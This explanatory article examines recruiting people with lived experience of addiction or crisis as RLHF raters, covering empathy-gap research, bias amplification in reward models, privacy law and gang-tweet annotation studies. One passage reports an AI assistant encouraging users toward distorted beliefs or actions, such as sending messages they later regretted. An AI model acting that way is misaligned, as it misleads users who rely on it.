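# Recruiting people with lived experience of distress, addiction or crisis to label emotional conversations for AI

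## What raters do, and why their own past might matter

Developers train and test conversational AI systems partly on the judgements of raters, people who score a reply or pick the better of two. When a conversation concerns distress, addiction or crisis, the rater has to decide what would help someone in a situation the rater may never have faced. One proposal is to recruit raters who have faced it, such as people in recovery from addiction, or peer supporters, who use their own experience of a condition to support others who have it. This first-hand knowledge is usually called lived experience.

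In an invented case, someone writes to a chatbot at two in the morning. They drank tonight after eight months sober, and they feel that those months now count for nothing. A rater later sees two candidate replies. One is a plan to pour away what is left, text someone from the recovery group, book an appointment in the morning, and remember that one night does not cancel eight months. The other is two sentences long, an acknowledgement that tonight sounds awful and a question about whether the person is safe and still craving a drink.

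A rater who has never had a drinking problem could well pick the plan, because it is complete, sensible and kind. A rater six years sober might pick the question, remembering that a list was no use at that hour. Or the same rater might pick the plan, since people who have got through something can be hard on those who fail at it. The person who wrote the message would probably want the question that night, because during a craving each instruction is one more thing to fail at. A month later, that person might wish somebody had told them to pour the bottle away. All of these rankings are reasonable, and the developer has to turn them into a single score.

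### From a label to a habit

Real rating tasks are usually more regimented than this. For *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) hired eight freelancers and trained each of them through phone calls totalling 30 minutes to an hour and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. The freelancers then marked about 10,000 replies to people seeking support online. They rated the warmth, understanding and interest in hearing more in each reply as strong, weak or absent. "I understand how you feel" counted as weak understanding, and "This must be terrifying" counted as strong. A reply that gave only advice counted as showing no empathy, so most of the plan in the relapse case would too, no matter what the rater thought of it. Raters still have to rely on their own sense of the situation where the written rules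 don't decide the rating.

Some testing also relies on raters. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 papers on language technology for mental health and found no human evaluation in about half of them.

The standard way to train a system on raters' labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank the system's outputs against criteria such as helpfulness or harm. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people have judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, a second model that can score any reply, including those no rater has seen. Fourth, the developer adjusts the conversational system to produce high-scoring replies more often. Some newer methods skip the reward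 model and train on the rankings directly, but they are just as vulnerable to flaws in the rankings.

A natural hope is that errors wash out when there are enough raters. Random errors do. Shared errors don't, and a little arithmetic shows why. Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

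$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a share $p$ of raters picks A, the gap that fits their choices is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose that people who had just relapsed would split evenly between the plan and the question, so the correct gap is zero, but that calm raters share a mild tilt and 60% of them pick the plan. The fitted gap is then $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Going from 100 calm raters to 10,000 cuts the uncertainty in that 60% from about five percentage points to half a point, but it doesn't correct the error in the gap.

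The last step can enlarge the error. Developers usually penalise the system for drifting from its starting behaviour, with a weight $\beta$ on the penalty, and the best solution multiplies the starting odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. If the two replies began level and $\beta$ is 0.2, a 60–40 tilt among raters produces odds of $1.5^5$, about 7.6 to 1, so the system offers the plan 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training seldom reaches the exact optimum. Because the reward model also scores replies to messages that no rater has read, the tilt can spread from conversations about relapse to similar ones.

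*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes an argument of this kind about raters who are distressed while they work. Its values are also illustrative and still need to be measured. The mechanism applies equally to a pool of raters who are all calm. There is some evidence that rater error in general is lopsided. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That result does not concern lived experience, but it means that the make-up of the pool can change what a system learns.

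In addition to human ratings, developers now train on synthetic data that they generate from written specifications of how a model should behave. But *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes human feedback as still central to this stage of training.

### The hot–cold empathy gap

The best-known reason to expect calm raters to share a bias comes from the behavioural economist George Loewenstein. In *Out of Control* (1996), he grouped hunger, pain, craving, fear and other strong emotions together as "visceral factors". He claimed that while a person feels one, it crowds out nearly every goal except relieving it, and that people give too little weight to visceral factors that they will feel later, that they felt in the past, or that somebody else is feeling now. The hot–cold empathy gap is the resulting tendency of people in a calm ("cold") state to underestimate how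 strongly an aroused ("hot") state drives behaviour.

Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people who were about to exercise at a campus gym to read about three hikers lost in the woods without food or water. They randomly assigned some to answer questions about the hikers before their workout and others just after it, when they were hot and thirsty. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that 57% of those asked before exercise thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88% of those asked after. When asked how they themselves would feel in the hikers' place, 61% chose thirst before exercise and 92% after. Nobody asked actual hikers, so the experiment shows that the two groups couldn't both be right, but not which one was. In the statistical analysis, readers' thirst affected their guesses about the hikers only by changing their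 guesses about themselves. People seem to judge a stranger's state by imagining their own in the same situation and assuming the two match, which psychologists call projection. What they imagine depends on how they feel at that moment.

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) summarises a smaller and more direct test, on addiction. Loewenstein and colleagues followed a very small group of 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking a substitute, buprenorphine. The participants made real choices between cash and an extra dose that they would receive five days later. They valued the extra dose at a median of $35 just after a dose and $60 just before one, when they were craving. *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, a later study with a different design, also found that craving affected how people valued things. As craving rose, people with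 opioid use disorder would pay more for goods connected with their drug use, but no more for other goods they liked equally well.

These participants knew craving well, yet a single dose was enough to make them discount it. This is a problem for the proposal to recruit people with past experience. Loewenstein cites a study of expectant mothers, most of whom planned to do without anaesthesia but changed their minds once labour became painful. Women who had given birth before did the same. Van Boven and colleagues reviewed the later research and concluded that long everyday experience of hot states does not stop people from misjudging them. "It just seems we don't learn about this," Loewenstein said in an interview for Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022).

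The gap also affects how people judge their own past experiences. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2006), people took a memory test while in pain from ice water. Afterwards, those who were comfortable underestimated how much the pain had worsened their performance. Only those who were exposed to ice water again judged its effect accurately.

Taken strictly, then, the theory favours raters who are in the hot state now. A rater six years sober is no more in that state than anyone else, but keeps knowledge of it. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) write in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* that people can remember what happened to them and that it was the worst they ever felt, but can't call the feeling back up. The theory doesn't settle whether that knowledge is enough to rank replies well.

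Contact with others in distress may also help people remember some of what they once felt. Loewenstein reports the writer Wiktor Osiatynski's suggestion that Alcoholics Anonymous works partly in this way, by having long-sober members meet newcomers whose misery is recent. If that is right, a peer supporter who sits with newcomers every week would make a better rater than someone equally long sober who no longer spends time with people in recovery.

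### Which judgement of the recipient's counts

All this assumes something for raters to be right or wrong about. The recipient is the person in distress who receives the reply, and the recipient's standard is what that person counts as helpful or harmful, either at the time or later. Raters stand in for it. The eight freelancers, for example, scored the empathy that a reply expressed, and Sharma, Miner and colleagues acknowledge that the person seeking support may perceive something different. They did not ask the seekers because doing so is difficult in such sensitive settings and carries ethical risks. (They also point to psychotherapy research in which expressed empathy goes along with good outcomes.)

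Asking the recipient would not settle the matter, because their answer may change over time. The person who relapsed wanted the question at two in the morning but endorsed the plan a month later. Smaller shifts happen in everyday use too. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their conversations with AI systems immediately and again about 44 hours later on average, when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the answer. Across 71 conversations with both ratings, trust changed 40 times and fell in 32 of those cases (p = .045). Most of the conversations were about homework, so the study is weak evidence about crises, but it does show that people may later change a rating they gave in the moment.

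In a larger study closer to the subject, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, and a separate set that users had rated. They looked for exchanges likely to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In the rated set, users gave these exchanges a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. Some users who had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude later expressed regret ("it wasn't me"). But most users who had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement and acted on it still held that belief.

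A developer who asks raters to apply the recipient's standard has to say whether that means the recipient during the crisis or the same person looking back later. The later verdict is calmer, but it isn't necessarily the true one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalises it as "reflective endorsement", which is how far a person still supports the way things went, judged by the preferences they hold at a chosen end point. Someone has to choose that end point, and the paper treats choices of this kind as value judgements. The hot–cold gap adds another problem, because a month later the person who relapsed is in a cold state and can no longer feel the force of that night. They also know how things turned out, which nobody knew then, and they may not remember what they could have borne to read.

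### Past, current and second-hand experience

That choice affects whom to recruit, because "lived experience" can be past or current. A rater with past experience has come through the episode and no longer feels it, so they resemble the recipient looking back, while a rater with current experience is still in it and resembles the recipient that night. In their research, Ruttan and colleagues distinguished these two groups from each other and from people who had never faced the event.

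The 13 people on buprenorphine had all stopped using heroin and would count as in recovery on any recruitment form, yet they moved between craving and calm around each dose. Asking applicants only whether they are in recovery won't show which state they will be in while labelling.

Some people's experience comes through a relative or friend. The mother of a man who keeps relapsing knows what the phone calls at night are like and which things she said made matters worse, but she has never felt the craving herself. In a conversation where her son is the recipient, she has only an observer's knowledge. If another frightened parent is writing to the chatbot, the mother has first-hand experience and her son does not.

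There are three views on who should do the rating. The first is that raters should have past experience of the condition, because they know first-hand how a reply feels to someone going through it. The second is that raters should have clinical training, because clinicians have seen many cases and have learned to keep their own history out of their judgement. The third is that a general pool of raters should be used, with each rater asked to recall and describe some relevant experience before labelling, a method called elicitation.

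They disagree on four questions. Do people who have been through distress, addiction or crisis read other people's feelings more accurately? Do they judge failure more harshly? How does the work affect them? And to what extent can a few of them represent the many people who will receive the replies?

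## Who labels conversations about distress now, and how raters with lived experience are recruited

Most research teams that label conversations about distress use people with clinical training, and often very few of them. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), Kim, a psychiatrist, sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum on suicide into four levels of risk. He also wrote the definitions of the levels and the AI prompt that the study later scored against his labels, though he wrote both before labelling anything. Two colleagues from his hospital department relabelled 20 of the posts and never differed from him by more than one level, but nobody else labelled the other 496.

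Research on eating disorders looks similar. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) relied on one specialist clinician, again a co-author, to review 268 AI replies. In *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), an AI model did the scoring and one clinician checked it on the replies to 30 questions, a total of 628 judgements. The model and the clinician gave the same risk rating 74% of the time, and when they differed, the model was usually more lenient. Wang and colleagues point out that with only one clinician, it is hard to tell a flaw in the AI judge from a quirk of the clinician.

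Other projects use small teams. Four mental health professionals, including two psychologists and a social worker, labelled 1,020 Reddit posts for Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues' *CRADLE BENCH* (2025), a test of whether AI systems notice crises such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. *ReDepress* (2025), a dataset on relapse into depression, used three clinical psychologists, all women aged 30 or younger. *MATCHA* (2026) had 21 raters with backgrounds in psychology, medicine, linguistics or related fields. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) used two PhD researchers, two licensed counsellors and two paid labellers who had worked with mental health data before. Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 replies for *What Users Cannot See* (2026).

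One reason for such small numbers is that computer scientists don't know many clinicians. For *Investigating the Data Management and Practices of Computing Researchers*, Eickman interviewed six US researchers who build mental health systems. One, a master's student, had no trouble interviewing students and other users but struggled to find psychotherapists. A clinician who joins as a co-author solves that problem, but one person's judgement then shapes the whole study.

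Clinical training also seems to produce more agreement on some judgements than others. For *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), five trained raters scored 180 turns from simulated conversations between AI systems and distressed users. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.88 on whether a reply directed the user towards help, but only 0.40 on whether it validated the user's emotions and 0.27 on whether it dismissed them. Choosing between the plan and the question in the relapse case is the kind of judgement on which raters agree less. Lived experience has the most room to add something to these judgements, although low agreement can also just mean that the written rules are vague.

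Some researchers use crowd workers. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) recruited 321 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to rate how distressed the people who wrote 1,198 Reddit posts were. The posts came from forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Each post went both to raters who shared the forum's identity and to raters who didn't. The odds of agreeing with the community's overall verdict were 1.18 times as high for raters who shared the identity, but only they knew which forum the post came from, so context may explain the small difference. The researchers call this way of labelling "virtually absent" from datasets about distress. The study screened raters for identity rather than experience of distress, so mothers could qualify whether or not they had ever been depressed.

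AI models are now used to extend raters' judgements to many more conversations. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) had four people sort 206 messages by type of crisis and two people score a sample of AI replies. They then chose the AI model whose output best matched the raters' judgements, and used it to sort 2,046 further messages and score 30,660 replies. A reward model similarly applies a small group's judgements to many more replies, so the choice of raters matters more than their number suggests.

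People who have been through distress are all over these datasets, but mostly as the authors of the posts. Gong, Dai and colleagues, in *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*, reviewed 229 datasets created since 2001. Most of the labels came from what users disclosed about themselves, from the forums they belonged to, or from other indirect signals. A person who writes that they have depression has supplied both the text and its label, and nobody asks them whether a given reply would have helped. (Clinicians don't fare that well either. Gong and colleagues complain that many teams bring them in late or hardly at all.)

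### Projects that have used lived experience

*Between Help and Harm* is one of the few projects to report lived experience among its raters. The four people who sorted the messages had backgrounds in psychology, mental health and lived experience, and all were co-authors. They disagreed most about anxiety. When one rater called a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time. It would be useful to know whether the raters who saw a crisis had been through panic themselves, but the agreement figures identify raters only as H1 to H4. Withholding that detail is reasonable, because saying which of the four co-authors had lived experience would publish a colleague's health history.

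In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 people who had been suicidal or harmed themselves, suffered violence from a partner, or misused drugs or alcohol. They turned each person's answers into a short case description in the present tense and gave it to two AI models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Later, 111 of the participants rated one model's response to their own case. About 86% agreed with the actions it suggested, and around 70% felt understood.

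These raters come unusually close to the recipient's standard because each judged a response to their own past. But the researchers wrote the descriptions of those pasts with help from GPT-4, and participants rated theirs only 3.16 out of 5 for accuracy on average, so they were judging replies to someone who only partly resembled them. The study also can't show that lived experience changed the scores, because nobody without such a past rated the same replies.

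Other projects consult people with lived experience without asking them to label anything. Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, had people with experience of depression try a chatbot and discuss its benefits and harms. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) is based on interviews with 20 people who reported a mental health diagnosis and had used AI for support. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) included focus groups with 14 clinicians and six patients. Consultation like this, or a standing advisory panel, can change what a developer builds and the written rules its raters follow. But it doesn't produce scores for individual replies, so developers can't use it directly to train a reward model.

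Published examples of labelling by people chosen for their lived experience are scarce, but the practice itself may be more common. The studies covered here are nearly all academic projects, and an AI company, charity or public body can hire such raters without publishing anything about them. At least two of the studies have authors affiliated with companies. The psychiatrist who labelled the suicide posts is at a firm called Wondi AI, and Vowels and colleagues list Kivira Health among their affiliations.

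### Deciding which experience counts

A developer that wants these raters first has to define the experience it is looking for. For the relapse case, "has had a drinking problem" is too loose, because it would admit someone who stopped once and never relapsed. "Has gone back to drinking after at least a month sober" would fit better. A diagnosis is easier to specify, and *A Conditional Companion* used a self-reported one, but it excludes anyone who never saw a doctor. Vowels and colleagues instead asked about events, then followed up on what had happened and when.

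The definition also has to separate first-hand from second-hand experience. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) offers a usable form, from a study of hate speech. People said whether their connection to the topic was direct personal experience, closeness to people affected, professional or academic work, or interest. They also said how long the connection had lasted and briefly described it. A form like that would distinguish the man who relapses from his mother, so a developer could decide which conversations each should rate.

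Vowels and colleagues turned away anyone who said that they were currently suicidal, in a violent relationship or misusing drugs or alcohol, and gave them a list of places to get help. The rule is understandable, but it leaves only people who are looking back on these experiences. People in a calm state tend to underestimate how strongly emotion affects someone in distress, which is known as the hot–cold empathy gap.

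### Finding people and checking what they say

Survey platforms are the quickest way to recruit. Vowels and colleagues recruited their 180 participants on Prolific between September and October 2024, and could contact them again there. Peer-support organisations are slower, but they can introduce a developer to people who still spend time with others in crisis, which may help them remember the hot state. Recovery groups are harder to approach. In its traditions, Alcoholics Anonymous forbids its groups from lending its name to outside enterprises and asks members to stay anonymous in the media. A developer could hire individual members, but couldn't expect a group to recruit for it. Each of these methods also misses people, most obviously those a group failed to help.

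Recruiters can check a claim of lived experience without medical records by asking about it twice. Munir and colleagues used Prolific's existing profile data to recruit 52 people with direct experience of the topic (immigration, minority religion, or gender and sexuality) and 52 without, then asked everyone again in the study's own form. The two answers matched for 97 of the 104. The other seven had been recruited as having no direct experience but then reported some, mostly because the profile question was narrower than the form. A comparison of raters with and without a history of addiction is likely to misclassify some people in the same way, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

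Asking the same question twice catches confusion better than lying, since someone who invents a history for the money can repeat it. Asking for detail helps more. Vowels and colleagues asked each participant 20 to 30 questions, including how old they were when the problem began, what triggered it and what helped them stop. But a chatbot can now write convincing answers to such questions. Munir and colleagues tried to discourage AI-written text by disabling pasting and asking people to use their own words. Recruiters can also ask about several conditions at once, so that applicants can't tell which answer gets them the work. Alternatively, a peer-support organisation can vouch for its own volunteers, so the developer never needs to see their histories.

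Applicants who are in crisis and short of money also have a reason to hide the crisis if it would disqualify them.

### Consent, pay and training

Applicants need to know what kind of material they will read, whether their labels will train a system or only test one, who will see what they disclose about themselves, and what happens if they stop. The raters for *Between Help and Harm* were co-authors and could pause or quit whenever they liked. A rater paid by the piece is less free to stop, because closing a conversation about suicide halfway through means losing income unless the developer pays for the time anyway. If a rater leaves, the developer can delete their health details on request, but can't easily remove the effect of their labels from a system already trained on them.

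Pay varies widely, and the best-qualified raters often get none. The psychiatrists who checked labels for Krishnan and colleagues worked for free, as did the co-authors who rated for Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues and the two counsellors on the Chinese project. The crowd workers who judged distress on Reddit got $10 an hour. Munir and colleagues paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars. Clinicians and academics can work unpaid because they have salaries, and co-authors also get a publication. Most people in early recovery have neither benefit, so a developer can't recruit them on the same unpaid terms.

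The hourly rate is also misleading for anyone on benefits. Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for disabled or older people with little money, isn't affected by the first $85 of monthly earnings for a person with no other income, but falls by one dollar for every two earned above that. Someone who labels for 30 hours in a month at $10 an hour earns $300 and loses $107.50 of benefit, which leaves them about $6.40 an hour. Sustained earnings above a monthly limit can end payments from Social Security Disability Insurance, another US scheme. Recruiters should explain this before people sign up, and offer hours that are few and regular enough to plan around.

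Clinical projects usually train raters until they agree. Byun and colleagues had two people label each post independently for the first three of ten rounds, and rewrote the rules after each disagreement. In *BigTokDetect*, Chu, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had 16 specialists in eating and body image disorders label TikTok videos about muscle-building. Pairs who disagreed met to explain their reasoning, then labelled the videos again. On the stricter of two measures, their agreement rose from 0.43–0.69 to 0.58–0.81.

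That is sensible if the disagreements are mistakes. But when a peer supporter and a psychologist discuss their labels, the peer supporter is quite likely to give way, because the psychologist has the written definitions and the professional standing. The developer would then lose the perspective it recruited the peer supporter to provide. By contrast, Krishnan and colleagues gave their two checking psychiatrists the written rules but no practice, because they wanted to see how the rules worked for somebody who hadn't helped to write them. A developer could do something similar by teaching its raters how the task works and what the safety rules are, and keeping their first, independent labels even if a discussion follows.

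Finally, the developer has to decide what to publish about its raters. *ReDepress* gives their profession, sex and age range, and the Chinese project adds years of experience and region. For raters with lived experience, readers would also need to know what the experience was, whether it was past or current, roughly how long ago it ended and how anyone checked it. A table of totals can show all this safely for 200 raters, but it could identify people if there are only four.

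### The record that recruitment creates

Recruiting people for their lived experience creates a record that a particular person has been suicidal or addicted, or has used illegal drugs. Even if the developer is careful with the questionnaire, a payment for "relapse rating, people in recovery only" reveals the same information. In the study by Vowels and colleagues, each participant's Prolific ID was linked to their answers because the researchers had to show everyone the right case. The platform knows whom it pays, so it could connect an ID to a person. If this information leaked, someone could lose a job or be harmed in a custody dispute.

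Most of the researchers Eickman interviewed worried about how to classify mental health data they had gathered outside a clinic. "This is not health data, but it's health data," one said. Answers on a recruitment form raise the same problem. HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, covers health care providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them, so it normally doesn't apply to a developer that asks prospective raters about addiction.

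European law is much clearer. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines health data as personal data that reveal a person's physical or mental health, and Recital 35 includes past health. The law therefore still covers the addiction history of a rater who has been sober for six years. Article 9 bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies, and the most likely exception here is the rater's explicit consent to a stated purpose. Article 7 allows the rater to withdraw that consent at any time.

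Consent also has to be free, which is the weak point in the developer's case. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent is not a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. European regulators therefore doubt that employees can usually consent freely to their employer's use of their data. An applicant who must disclose an addiction to get paid work is in a similar position. The developer's case is stronger if the applicant loses little by refusing, for example because the same work is open to them in a general pool.

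Article 5 requires organisations to collect no more data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. For a developer, that could mean storing only a "qualifies" mark and deleting the person's screening answers, or having a charity that already knows the people keep their names. Article 35 requires a formal risk assessment before any large-scale processing of health data.

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act limits when employers can ask potential raters about lived experience that may count as a disability. Before making a job offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is. After an offer it may ask, provided that it asks everyone entering the same kind of job, and it must keep the answers in separate, confidential medical files. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these rules, treats questions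 about past drug addiction or treatment for it as questions about disability, so an employer can't ask them before an offer to find out whether a rater qualifies. The Commission does allow employers to ask at that stage about current illegal drug use, which the Act does not protect and which would rule a rater out.

The Act doesn't stop employers from preferring people with a disability, because people without one can't sue under it over that preference. The difficulty is mainly when to ask about an applicant's history. An employer can describe the work openly in the advertisement, make a conditional offer, and then ask. But these rules protect only employees and job applicants at employers with 15 or more staff. People who rate through survey platforms usually work as independent contractors and generally fall outside them. A platform can therefore ask about past addiction at the start,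 and the Act's confidentiality rule for medical files won't cover the answers.

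## The case for choosing raters who have been through it

Hiring raters for their lived experience takes time, money and legal care, and it puts their privacy at some risk. It is worth doing only if these raters know something that other raters don't, or have a right to be heard that others lack, and supporters believe both are true.

Some of the fullest arguments for choosing these raters come from research on gang violence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) describe hiring two young men in Chicago, both former gang members, to explain tweets by young people with gang ties. The researchers were building software to detect tweets that expressed aggression or loss, so that social and outreach workers could step in before an online quarrel led to a shooting.

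### What experience might teach a rater

Much of the two men's contribution was vocabulary. An emoji of clapping hands could stand for shooting someone. "Lacking" meant being off guard or without a gun. One writer used "smoking" with a dead rival's name to boast of having killed him, though the tweet looked like a remark about marijuana. The experts also recognised lyrics from a song by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk in a tweet that seemed to deny any part in a real death. Without the experts' help, the researchers would have marked many song lyrics as aggression.

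People in distress have their own coded phrases. In twelve-step recovery groups, to "go back out" means to start drinking or using drugs again. If the person in the relapse case had written "I went back out tonight", a rater who didn't know the phrase might have preferred a cheerful reply about the evening.

The two men did not think of what they knew as expertise. They couldn't tell which facts outsiders already knew, so they often left out the important ones. Frey and colleagues had them label tweets alongside people who knew nothing about gangs, which revealed the missing facts. A developer who writes the rating rules first and consults people with lived experience afterwards could easily miss similar knowledge, because nobody would think to mention it.

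But vocabulary can be taught, which weakens the case for having people with lived experience do the labelling. The researchers used the men's explanations of 185 tweets to train social work students, who then labelled the main collection. One student worked out a tweet that neither man had explained, using emoji and slang they had explained elsewhere. The men still settled some disagreements between students and kept explaining new references, because the gang conflicts changed constantly. Recovery slang probably changes more slowly than gang conflicts do, so a glossary of it would last longer.

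A glossary is less useful for teaching raters which well-meant replies hurt. "One night does not cancel eight months" is true and kind, but someone who has relapsed may remember hearing it as a sign that the other person wanted the conversation to be over. A rater who has only ever said such things to others would have little reason to suspect this, because nothing in the wording suggests it.

A study by Vowels and colleagues offers a hint of what raters with lived experience can add. Participants judged AI responses to their own past experiences. Among those who had been suicidal or had harmed themselves, 86% agreed with the actions the model suggested, but only 64% thought the response would have made them feel understood. Some participants called the responses generic or "robotic". Someone checking only whether the advice was sound would have passed most of the responses, though raters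 without that history might also have noticed the robotic tone.

The remaining argument is about fairness. Supporters would still object to leaving labeling decisions to outsiders even if outsiders could learn the vocabulary and the sensitive subjects. Frey and colleagues argue that algorithms will probably reinforce existing inequalities if the people who build them remain distant from the people they affect. This argument doesn't depend on who labels more accurately, just as a patient's seat on a hospital board doesn't depend on the patient's skill at diagnosis.

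To give people with lived experience a real say, a developer would have to involve them in writing the instructions and the answer options as well as in labelling. The people interviewed for *A Conditional Companion* found AI useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, and liked being able to decide how fast to open up. They considered it inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. Somebody who takes that view might reject both the plan and the question in the relapse case and want the chatbot to help bring in another person, but a rater who has to pick the better of two replies cannot express this.

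The fairness argument is clearest for people who will use the system. A rater who has been sober for six years has some claim to speak for those users, but may never use the chatbot.

### Two experts, two students and 1,851 tweets

The closest early test of these claims comes from the same Chicago project. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) compared how two local experts and two social work students labelled the same 1,851 tweets, all with images. A violence prevention organisation chose the experts for their knowledge of the local language and gang activity. One was a man in his early twenties who belonged to the community, the other was a woman in her late twenties who worked for the organisation, and both were African American. People can have this knowledge without having been in a gang, so the study is about living close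 to gang violence and only perhaps about having taken part in it.

The students were both women in their early twenties, one African American and one white. They learned about the area and its gangs, spent a week observing 20 Twitter users, and got feedback on 100 practice tweets. The experts learned only how to use the software and what the project was for. The researchers deliberately gave them no definitions of the three labels, because they wanted the experts to show what the labels ought to mean. Patton and colleagues report how often each person used each label:

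| Label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The experts and students differed greatly only on aggression. Combining these rates with the published rates of disagreement shows that both students marked aggression on only about 1% of the tweets, while both experts marked it on about 10%. At least one expert saw aggression on roughly 330 tweets where neither student did, and the opposite happened on roughly 20.

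In interviews, the experts explained some of their choices. They could tell "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. To an outsider, both look like friends posing for a photo. One expert recognised a handmade card as the kind people make in prison and send home, so labelled the tweet as loss. In a drawing of several faces, the experts recognised local rappers who had died by violence.

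Hand gestures mattered most in the statistical analysis. The groups disagreed about aggression on about 42% of the 572 tweets that included them, compared with about 9% of the rest.

Hiring more students would not have uncovered this. Research teams usually find difficult items by looking for disagreement between raters, and that worked for guns. The students disagreed about aggression on roughly 37% of the tweets that showed a handgun, compared with under 6% overall. Hand gestures caused no extra disagreement and did not make either student significantly more likely to mark aggression. The students agreed because neither could read the signs. More students with the same training would probably have agreed with them, which would have made the labels look more reliable. If the experts were right, this is a real case of the shared error that adding more calm raters cannot correct.

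Combining the labels can then hide what the experts saw. Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, used the same tweets to train software. At least one rater had marked aggression on 457 of them, but a majority had done so on only 185, which is 60% fewer. For loss, the number fell from 397 to 308, or by 22%. A developer who hires a few raters for knowledge that the others lack, and then takes a majority vote, will lose much of that knowledge.

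Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, from what was visible in each image, where the students and experts would disagree. It did far better than chance after only about 50 tweets. A developer could use a similar model to send experts only the items where disagreement is likely, which would cost less than having them label everything.

The pattern reversed for images of a joint. The groups disagreed about substance use on about 46 of the 185 tweets that showed one, and in around 95% of those cases the students had marked substance use and the experts hadn't. This counts against the idea that the experts marked anything that looked like trouble, but it isn't clear evidence that their labels were better. The project's definition, as Blandfort and colleagues give it, covered any image that showed a drug other than cigarettes or alcohol, so the students were right under that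 definition. The experts had not been given the definition and may have regarded a joint as an ordinary part of a picture that was about something else.

Lived experience could help or harm a rater's judgement of conversations about distress. A rater who has lived among heavy drinkers might recognise that a remark about last night's drinking is harmless, but might also miss a warning sign because it sounds normal to them.

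### Knowledge or caution

None of these figures shows that the experts were right, because nobody asked the young people who posted the tweets what they had meant. Blandfort and colleagues tried to get the young people's consent to the research, but none replied. The labels therefore couldn't be checked against anything like a recipient's standard, and Patton and colleagues doubt that a single correct label exists.

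They also suggest a reason for the gap that has little to do with how well each group reads tweets. The experts may have marked more aggression to keep their community safe, since missing a real threat could mean the death of someone they know, while for a student it would be a minor inconvenience. The students may have marked less for fear of stereotyping young Black people.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a rater believes that a tweet is a real threat with probability $p$. Missing a real threat has a cost $M$, and raising a false alarm has a cost $F$. Marking the tweet is the better choice when the expected cost of a miss, $pM$, is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, $(1-p)F$, which works out as

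$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

A student who thinks a false alarm is as bad as a missed threat should mark a tweet when the chance of a threat is above 50%. An expert who thinks a miss is nine times as bad should mark it above 10%. If both put the chance at 20%, they will give opposite labels even though they read the tweet the same way. These numbers are invented, but yes-or-no labels alone can't rule out that raters disagree because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

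Caution is probably only part of the explanation, since it doesn't easily explain why hand gestures made no difference to the students. The missing definitions may also have played a part, because the experts could have meant something broader by "aggression". Haste may have contributed too, since the experts usually finished labelling within 48 hours of receiving the tweets and admitted in the interviews that they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident. With only two people on each side, one unusual rater can also shift the result.

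Researchers could separate knowledge from caution by asking raters separately how likely the writer is to mean a message as a threat and whether an outreach worker should hear about it. The same approach would work for a chatbot, with raters first estimating how likely the person is to be in danger and then saying whether the reply should turn to safety.

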